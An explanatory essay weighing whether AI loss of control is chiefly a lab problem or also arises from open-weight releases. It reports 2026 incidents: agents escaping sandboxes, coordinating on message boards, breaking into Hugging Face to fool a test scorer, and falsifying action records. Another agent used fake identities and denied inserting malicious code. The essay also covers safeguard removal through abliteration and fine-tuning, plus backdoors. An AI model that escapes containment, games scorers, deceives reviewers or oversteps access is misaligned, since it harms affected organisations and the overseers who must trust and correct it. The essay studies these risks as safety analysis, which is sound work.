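# Whether loss of control is mainly a problem for AI labs or also for open-model releases by other actors

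## What loss of control is, and the two positions on where it would happen

Loss of control over artificial intelligence occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The concern is nearly as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks published in February 2026, lists Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among those who raised it. It has become more pressing with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out long tasks on its own with access to tools such as a web browser or a company's servers. Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about where it would arise. Many expect it inside the labs, the companies that train models at or near the frontier of capability. Others think that models anyone can download and run pose a separate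 danger that the labs' precautions do not cover.

### What counts as losing control

Published definitions of loss of control differ on how severe a case must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, complained that the term covers a very wide spectrum. On the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails qualifies. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme that sorts cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A "deviation"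 is low on both, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and a "strict" one is severe and persistent. Furze, in *Rogue AI*, mentions an AI assistant that bumped a stranger off a gym waitlist, which would be a deviation at most.

They also differ over whose control is at stake, which matters for open models. For Uuk and colleagues, developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. A definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, instead concerns the operator, meaning whoever runs the model. As quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, it says that the operator can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or return the system to a safe state. When a lab runs its own model on its own servers, it is both developer and operator, so the difference hardly matters. But when a developer releases a model for download, it gives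 up the ability to steer every copy. A strictly developer-centred definition would therefore count each such release as a loss of control, which is surely too broad. For these models, the sensible question is whether the operator can still correct or stop the system and, if the operator has abandoned it, whether anyone else can.

The dispute concerns what the literature calls active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or resists oversight, rather than the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that oversight stops being practical. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause humans to lose control even if no AI gains it. If that is right, weaker models could also be a risk, because they might cause a lot of disruption without being able to hold on to power.

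A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control. One organisation might therefore be able to control a model that another could not.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Someone who gets a model's help in making a biological weapon is misusing the model, which is doing what its user wants. A recent example of loss of control, by contrast, is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom called it the clearest warning shot so far.

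Some cases can involve both misuse and loss of control. In April 2023 an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT on AutoGPT, an early, primitive agent framework, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It did no serious damage. Andrew Dickson (2025), in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, cites it as evidence that somebody will try almost anything an agent makes possible. A project like this begins as misuse, or as a stunt, because the system is following instructions. It becomes loss of control when the operator, or anyone else responsible for the system, wants to stop it and cannot, which does not happen with a weak agent.

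Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence that loss of control could come with a stronger AI system. They examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (an AI system obtaining computers and running copies of itself on them without human help). Overall, they graded the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a measure of its quality and not an estimate of probability. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none showed convincingly that its results would carry over to the real world. The assessment also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so we can infer little from it about the much more capable agents of late 2026.

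### Closed and open-weight models

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, and whoever has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them. Outsiders reach such a model through the developer's service or, if the lab uses it only for its own work, not at all. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. (Many writers, Dickson included, call these "open source" models or simply "open models".)

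| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor its use | The developer, for all users | Each operator, for their own copy |
| Who can change it | The developer | Anyone who has downloaded the weights |
| Who can stop it | The developer, for everyone at once | Each operator, one copy at a time |

One exception to the right-hand column is that a cloud company hosting an open-weight model can watch its customers and cut them off, although a customer who objects can take the same weights elsewhere. Nobody has an overview of all the copies. Stephen Casper, a researcher on open-weight safety, stressed in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that such models spread quickly and permanently, and that anyone running one can trivially switch off safeguards outside the model itself.

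The left-hand column describes powers that a lab may fail to use, for example by monitoring badly or noticing a problem too late. But someone is still in a position to act, and the argument for treating loss of control as a problem for labs depends on this.

### The labs position and its premises

Dickson's post, from early 2025, describes a week in August 2024 at the Constellation research centre, where Dickson talked with researchers working on AI control. Nearly all of that work concerned models inside leading labs. Dickson asked several of the researchers whether powerful open models, which were already reaching users everywhere, were also a major source of risk. They were generally much less worried about those. The reason they gave most often was that the labs' closed models were more capable, so loss-of-control risks would appear there first, and the world would then have time to manage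 the risk from open models. Dickson called this view "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem" and believed some version of it was the majority opinion.

This is a critic's summary of informal conversations, with no names and no count, so it is poor evidence of how many researchers hold the view. It does set out the reasoning clearly enough to take apart. The argument needs four premises:

1. Danger appears first in the leading labs, because their models are the most capable.
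2. The labs recognise the danger and disclose it.
3. The capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it, is long enough for others to act.
4. Developers then stop releasing models at the dangerous level, by choice or because governments force them to.

All four premises have to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. All four would then hold together about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The first premise is a claim about sequence, and one can accept it without accepting anything about what happens a year later. Dickson largely accepts it and disputes the others, arguing that labs might keep quiet, that researchers have no agreed standard for what a serious control risk looks like, that the lag is short compared with the time legislation takes,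 and that neither developers nor governments have committed themselves to ending releases.

Some defenders assume that leading models that are under control can contain the rest, so their position does not depend on open-model releases ending. A researcher who replied beneath Dickson's post argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, even while others build misaligned systems without safeguards. The controlled models could defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, took this further in an exchange beneath Dickson's next post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025), which faulted such scenarios for ignoring or playing down open models. Kokotajlo argued that progress in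 *AI 2027* accelerates so sharply that an open-weight model a year behind would arrive in a world already full of superintelligent systems and would hardly matter, but said more than once that this was not a confident view.

By February 2026, when Dickson published *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, containment had become by far the most common reply in Dickson's conversations. It is hard to tell whether opinion had moved or Dickson was talking to different people. Either way, containment is a different argument, which can hold even if a lab stays silent and releases continue. But it requires that the leading models are themselves under control and that they are much stronger than the open models, however many months ahead they are. Dickson asked Kokotajlo how a rogue model with the abilities of the 2027 frontier could be frightening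 in 2027 and not worth a mention in 2028. Kokotajlo replied, in effect, that the model's danger depends on what else is running by then, and so on how fast progress accelerates. Someone who expects slower acceleration has much less reason to be reassured by the containment premise.

### The open-models position and four routes outside the labs

The opposing position focuses on who operates the model. Dickson grants that a lab, or even a state in an arms race, would probably maintain some basic precautions because it has the budget and an interest in staying in charge, but nobody can assume the same of everyone who downloads a model. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), made the general point that open-weight AI is outside central control by design, so no developer can permanently align it against misuse or loss of control.

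The modest version of this position is that open-weight models pose a separate loss-of-control risk, which the labs' precautions do not cover. Dickson makes the stronger claim that this risk is at least as severe as the one inside labs. The modest claim is much easier to defend, and it could be true even if danger appears first in a lab. Most of Dickson's evidence is about how hard the risk is to mitigate, but supporting the stronger claim also requires knowing how much damage a somewhat weaker model could do.

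Loss of control might come about outside the labs by four routes. The most ordinary begins with a careless operator who wants an agent to earn money or save work, gives it wide permissions and doesn't watch it. Dickson expects people to run agents without safeguards in capital markets, for instance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an agent's environment that matter: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the agent can act through, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to act that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Lab staff can limit an agent's access and permissions and check one another's decisions, whereas a private operator may decide alone.

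An operator may also give up control on purpose, as ChaosGPT's developer tried to do. One possible motive is malice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the belief that humans should have less control over AI and an emotional attachment to AI that leads some people to want restrictions lifted for ethical reasons. It is very uncertain how common these motives are, but if a model is freely available, a few people would be enough to make the attempt.

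A third route is later training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, from which people have deliberately removed the safety guardrails. The most direct effect of this tampering is on misuse, because a model that never refuses is more obedient to its operator. Accidental changes are closer to loss of control. In an experiment from early 2025 that Dickson describes, researchers trained models on one narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then also behaved badly on unrelated prompts, asserting that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. An operator could, in principle, produce a misaligned model this way without meaning to or noticing.

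Lastly, outsiders might use open models to build stronger ones, either by training them further or by having them do AI research. Only this route, of the four, challenges the first premise of the labs position, because the most dangerous system might then emerge outside a leading lab. The evidence in this debate is thin. A commenter on Dickson's second post pointed to DeepScaleR, a small model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of extra training but was poor at everything else. This shows that cheap training can add abilities, but gaining one narrow skill is far from overtaking a lab.

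Computing power partly limits what people can do with published weights. The weights give anyone the model, as another commenter observed, but not the hardware to run it on a large scale. Generating instructions for a weapon takes very little computation. Running thousands of copies to do AI research, or to outlast attempts to shut them down, takes far more. Releasing weights may therefore do more to enable some kinds of misuse than to enable the gravest kinds of loss of control.

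### Three questions that get confused

Arguments between the two camps tend to confuse where the risk is largest, where research is most useful, and who is responsible. The researcher who replied to Dickson objected to part of this confusion. The researcher studies techniques a developer can use to reduce the risk from its models. This work has to assume a developer willing to use them, but that doesn't imply all developers will be willing. Control research's focus on labs, which prompted Dickson's question, is therefore weak evidence about where the danger lies.

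Even if open models carried most of the risk, technical research on controlling them might achieve little, because the least cautious operators would ignore the results. Another commenter, who shared Dickson's alarm, doubted that much more research was needed and wanted people to advocate for limits on what developers release.

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a developer keeps its model closed and in-house, because one company has trained it, runs it and can shut it down. With open weights, one firm trains and publishes the model, someone else may retrain it, a cloud company may host it, and the operator decides what it is allowed to do. The firm that published the model can no longer recall it, and an operator who deliberately let an agent loose may be fully to blame but equally unable to get it back under control. According to Transformer, the decision to release rests solely on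 the developer's judgment, with no shared standards. That decision is also the developer's last chance to prevent what later operators do with the model.

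## Why loss of control may appear first inside the labs

The first premise of the labs position is that the first AI system to slip out of human control will be one that a leading lab is running. The argument for this premise starts from what labs have that other operators lack. Since July 2026, a series of disclosures about models that broke out of their test environments at OpenAI and elsewhere has also provided direct evidence.

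### What labs have and other operators lack

A lab has its most capable model to itself until release, and it never releases some models. It also works with models that may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, as OpenAI noted in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). New kinds of misbehaviour therefore tend to appear inside a lab first. In July 2026 OpenAI described how a new model behaved in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in which an agent does its work. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

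Labs also give their models unusually good opportunities to undermine human control. A customer's agent may have a browser and a few accounts, while an agent at a lab may edit the lab's own code, run jobs on its computing clusters and help to train its successor. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People supervised the work, but a misaligned model in that position could still interfere with its successor's training or with the safety research meant to catch it.

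METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied what agents inside labs could do with such access. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which copies of a model run without authorisation, but could not keep those copies running against an active effort to shut them down. By Anthropic's figures, Claude was leading almost none of the company's research at that time, so the opportunities have grown since.

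Computing power is another reason loss of control may appear first inside the labs. Raising a model's general ability takes training on a scale that few organisations outside them can afford. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, recalled objecting to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open with its work. He and others then assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who obtained one could be a frontier lab. Progress turned out to depend on enormous training runs instead, and he wrote that the holders of open weights today "can use it but not improve upon it". That is too strong if taken literally, since cheap retraining can remove a model's refusals or add a narrow skill.

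Alexander also argues that nobody, including the companies, yet knows how to align AI, and so rejects the idea that companies have AI under control and hobbyists are about to undermine that control. If that is so, the most dangerous combination is a very capable model, an unsolved alignment problem and a great deal of computing power, and the labs have all three.

### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks asks an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test on several models, including the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. It left off the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access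 and no approved way to contact the others. However, agents could install software through a shared internal service, which eventually gave them a way out.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the behaviour had started in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get online through the shared service, and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the service, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found notes there and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this at about the time it happened, but the people in charge of incident response did not learn how much it mattered.

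On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the volume of agent activity caused an outage of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

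The agents were back on the internet a day later, with a new message board. By then OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One of them acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next three days about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

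Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. That day, a security alert finally led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. OpenAI linked the runs to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July.

The agents did all this to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the intended way. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI describes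 the break-in as an attempt to find solutions. METR, which read the agents' reasoning more closely on this point, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the attack did not improve the agents' results.

So the incident is not evidence of a plan to escape human control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The agents' reasoning is still disturbing, because many wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and went ahead anyway. One paused over whether it had permission until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as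 authorisation. Some refused and left, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Agents also falsified the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than human reviewers.

METR's numbers are estimates. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, their account and OpenAI's agree on the main course of events.

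In the scheme that Uuk and colleagues describe, this incident would be a bounded loss of control at worst, harmful but possible to interrupt. For eleven days in July the agents acted against OpenAI's wishes and nobody corrected them, because nobody responsible had understood what was going on. When staff did act, they could stop the runs. On 27 June they could have stopped one but decided not to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and treats "real loss of control" as something that more capable models could make possible.

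### Other escapes in 2026

Within weeks, on 4 August, OpenAI and AISI both disclosed more cases, as reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). In one of OpenAI's two cases, a model broke into a real website. In the worst of AISI's, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake accounts based on real people and used them to lobby one of the maintainers. When a bystander pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its changes to look harmless.

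Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*. All three happened at outside organisations that were evaluating its models, where the network isolation was misconfigured. Two of the affected companies did not know about the escapes until Anthropic told them. Meta is also among the developers whose models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

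OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages, including advice on getting round sandbox restrictions, eSecurity Planet reported in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. When the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. In June, another OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

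Some of these escapes happened outside the labs. AISI is a government body, and Anthropic's three cases began on the systems of its evaluation partners. Every case involved a leading lab's model and an operator who tested it for dangerous abilities without containing it properly. A strict version of the labs position, that the danger stays inside the labs until they release the models, is therefore already wrong. A looser version is still defensible, because the models always came from the labs and a lab was sometimes the only party able to find out what had happened.

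### OpenAI's pauses and its new containment

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by slowing down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended its monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors read a model's reasoning and actions. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power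 as the monitored models use.

These arrangements had their first serious test on 20 September. During training, a research model was working on a search task with an offline copy of the web instead of internet access. It found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to ask a public chatbot a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

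The harm was trivial, but OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company admitted this in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, although it called full safety cases an aspiration for now.

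The containment that followed is much stricter. OpenAI described it in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal deployment and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without any connection to the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached it anyway, the job stops automatically. A central system can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, and they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It is far better for a lab to learn this from its own tests than from a victim, but the results suggest that containing such models is still an unfinished engineering problem, even for a company that can spend heavily on it.

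### How far the incidents support the labs position

The incidents give good support to the view that loss of control may appear first inside the labs. No outsider could have run the model behind the worst of them, and its bad habits came partly from the lab's own training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. Only an organisation that does large-scale reinforcement learning is likely to create these habits from scratch. However, the developers of the best open-weight models also do this kind of training, and any habits their models pick up would be in the weights they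 publish.

Computing power also made a difference. OpenAI let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of model access, mostly to analyse some 1,300 transcripts from a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched. Few people who download a model could pay for tests on OpenAI's scale, so an accident that depends on thousands of persistent agents finding one another would probably happen at a lab first.

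This barrier is weaker than it looks. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single copy didn't need extraordinary hardware, and a large company or a state could run many copies of an open-weight model. Not every escape in 2026 involved a swarm, either. The agent that lobbied the open-source maintainer used only a handful of fake identities.

Incidents at labs are also more likely to come to light, because labs log what their agents do, and some search the logs and publish what they find. Even so, OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing, and Anthropic found its three cases only by reviewing old runs. If a private operator's open-weight agent had done something similar, quite possibly nobody would have reviewed its runs. So although the record is good evidence that labs can lose control of their models, it is much weaker evidence that nobody else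 has.

The strongest evidence for the labs position is that in July OpenAI had left off safeguards that its later checks suggest would have helped. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a task) and the surrounding software of its commercial products. These could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions before they go ahead would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI's current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

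There are reasons to discount this a little. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it had improved its monitor with hindsight before testing it on the same events. METR did not check the result because its investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also cites research, some of it by scientists at Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives. The July agents falsified records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and a model that did disguise it would be harder to catch. The September escape also happened with monitoring switched on. Even so, the comparison is encouraging for well-equipped labs, since the model had under three hours in September, while the agents had eleven days in July.

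An open-weight model, though, normally runs as OpenAI's models did in July, without monitoring or review unless its operator adds them. The comparison is inexact because a published model has usually finished its safety training, which an internal research model may not have, and most people who run a published model will not give it impossible hacking tasks and an enormous budget. But a released model also took part in the July attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were using every day behind its safeguards, reproduced one of the exploits against Hugging Face and copied some of its private data. They were following the internal model's lead, and it is unclear how far they would have got alone. If a commercial model can do this with its safeguards off, an open-weight model could do the same once it matches a lab's products, even if it still trails the lab's secret research.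 OpenAI itself expects open models to have comparable abilities soon.

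## Which safeguards are lost when a model's weights are published

When OpenAI finally understood what its agents were doing in July 2026, it could end their runs because they were working on its own systems, and it could tighten its monitoring before running anything similar again. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither for the copies that other people run. Some of the safeguards it gives up protect mainly against bad users, while others protect against the model itself, so they are not all equally relevant to loss of control.

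### What a developer gives up, and who could take over

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer loses control of a model when its weights become public. Other people can then take over some of the developer's work, though often nothing obliges them to.

| Safeguard | What the developer of a closed model can do | What remains once the weights are public | Who could take it over |
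|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests and respect limits, and retrain it if that fails | The training, until someone trains it away | Anyone who retrains the model |
| Filters | Screen every prompt and answer | Any filter the developer publishes with the model, which operators can switch off | The operator, or a cloud company hosting the model |
| Monitoring | Watch all use and look for patterns across customers | No view of privately run copies | The operator, or a cloud company for its own customers |
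| Access limits | Check who customers are, cap their use and ban them | Licence terms | Download sites, cloud companies, and the operator for an agent's permissions |
| Patching | Update the model for everyone at once | A new version that operators may ignore | Each operator |
| Recall | Withdraw the model or go back to an older one | Removal from the developer's own pages | Download sites, for the copies they host |
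| Shutdown | Stop every copy | No power over copies elsewhere | The operator, or the cloud company whose machines run the copy |

The only safeguard contained in a model's weights is its trained behaviour. The remaining risk from a published model therefore depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

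*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of patching and recall with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a correction but could not have made anyone install it.

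Download sites can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but removal does not reach copies people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Cloud companies have more leverage over the largest models, because these take a lot of computing power and expertise to run. The law can also shift some responsibility to people who modify a model. Tse and colleagues explain that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, anyone who changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly enough becomes its provider.

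A careful operator of a published model may control it more tightly than a lab's customer can, because the operator can inspect the model's internal workings, log everything it does and cut off its network connection. But safeguards like these are optional once the weights are published, and the least careful operators are the most likely to skip them.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. According to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) through a hosted service, which can override its safeguards. But a developer that discovers such an attack can block the account and fix the weakness, whereas someone who has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model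 can keep the result and share it.

### How well trained safeguards withstand tampering

In late 2025, a search of Hugging Face for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated" found some 7,000 models, Casper said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Abliteration edits a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. The figure counts uploads, many of them presumably variants of the same few models, and doesn't measure how many people use them. But somebody with no technical skill can download a model whose safeguards another person has already removed. A pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

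Removing the safeguards takes little work. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples broke a model's safety training. An attacker does not have to write the examples, because a safety-trained model will produce them when prompted in the right way.

Several research groups have tried to build defences that survive fine-tuning, and they often report withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Other researchers' attacks on the same defences are then much more successful. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In the talk, Casper put the figure lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.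 Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it is unclear whether such a defence could ever be much of an obstacle.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works considerably better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons before training their models. The models scored close to chance on tests of that knowledge and kept their general abilities. They still scored well below an unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of the missing material, according to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power used in training. In the talk, Casper described it as about a tenfold improvement over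 defences added after training.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning. Results also vary with how developers filter the data, and OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

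For loss of control, the bigger limitation is what filtering can remove. It seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, but Casper and colleagues report that it has not had durable effects on simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. A misaligned agent needs to plan, write code and perhaps break into computers, but it does not need to know virology. A developer can hardly remove planning and coding from a model that it wants people to use as an agent. It is still an open question whether filtering could remove offensive hacking skills and leave defensive security skills intact.

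Few developers have reported using even the methods that exist. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of popular language models released in 2025 by ten organisations that publish open weights. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. One reported tests in which it tampered with its own model, gpt-oss, before release. None mentioned training models to resist tampering, releasing them in stages or tracing copies afterwards, although developers may use methods they don't document. The gpt-oss tests covered dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, so they provide little evidence about whether tampering makes a model harder to control.

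### Which losses matter for loss of control

An operator who removes a model's refusals usually gets the more obedient model they wanted, and the likely result is misuse. But a tendency to refuse can also restrain an agent when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In July, some of OpenAI's agents declined to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, although most joined in. A model trained not to refuse might be less likely to decline. This is speculative, because research on uncensored models has mostly looked at how they respond to harmful requests.

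Unintended changes are a clearer concern. Tse and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training. A company that adapts a downloaded model to legal drafting, for example, may therefore make the model less safe, and it will not find out unless it tests the model again. The insecure-code experiment that Dickson described suggests the effects can be worse, since those models began to behave badly in ways unrelated to code. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model runs similar risks, but the developer's filters and monitoring are still in place.

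Part of the explanation seems to be that safety training is shallow. According to research collected in *Beyond Safe Data*, it mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers and depends on a small fraction of the model's neurons. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical account of why later fine-tuning can reverse alignment.

Bad behaviour can be harder to remove from a model than good behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* also cites work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input switches on, survived several kinds of safety training. An open-weight model often passes through several parties before it reaches an operator, and any of them could insert a backdoor. The operator could then lose control of the model to whoever planted the backdoor. This would be misuse, but the operator would find it very hard to distinguish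 from a model going wrong by itself.

The lack of central monitoring matters for loss of control because a misaligned agent may give its operator no reason to complain. If many agents were bypassing their restrictions in the same way, a developer that saw all the traffic might notice the pattern, whereas separate operators would each see one odd incident or nothing.

Publishing a model's weights also removes the developer's ability to correct a flaw for everyone, as the developer of a closed model can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, such as an ability to circumvent monitoring systems. Tse and colleagues add that if a few published models underlie a large share of the products in use, one uncorrected flaw can cause many failures at once.

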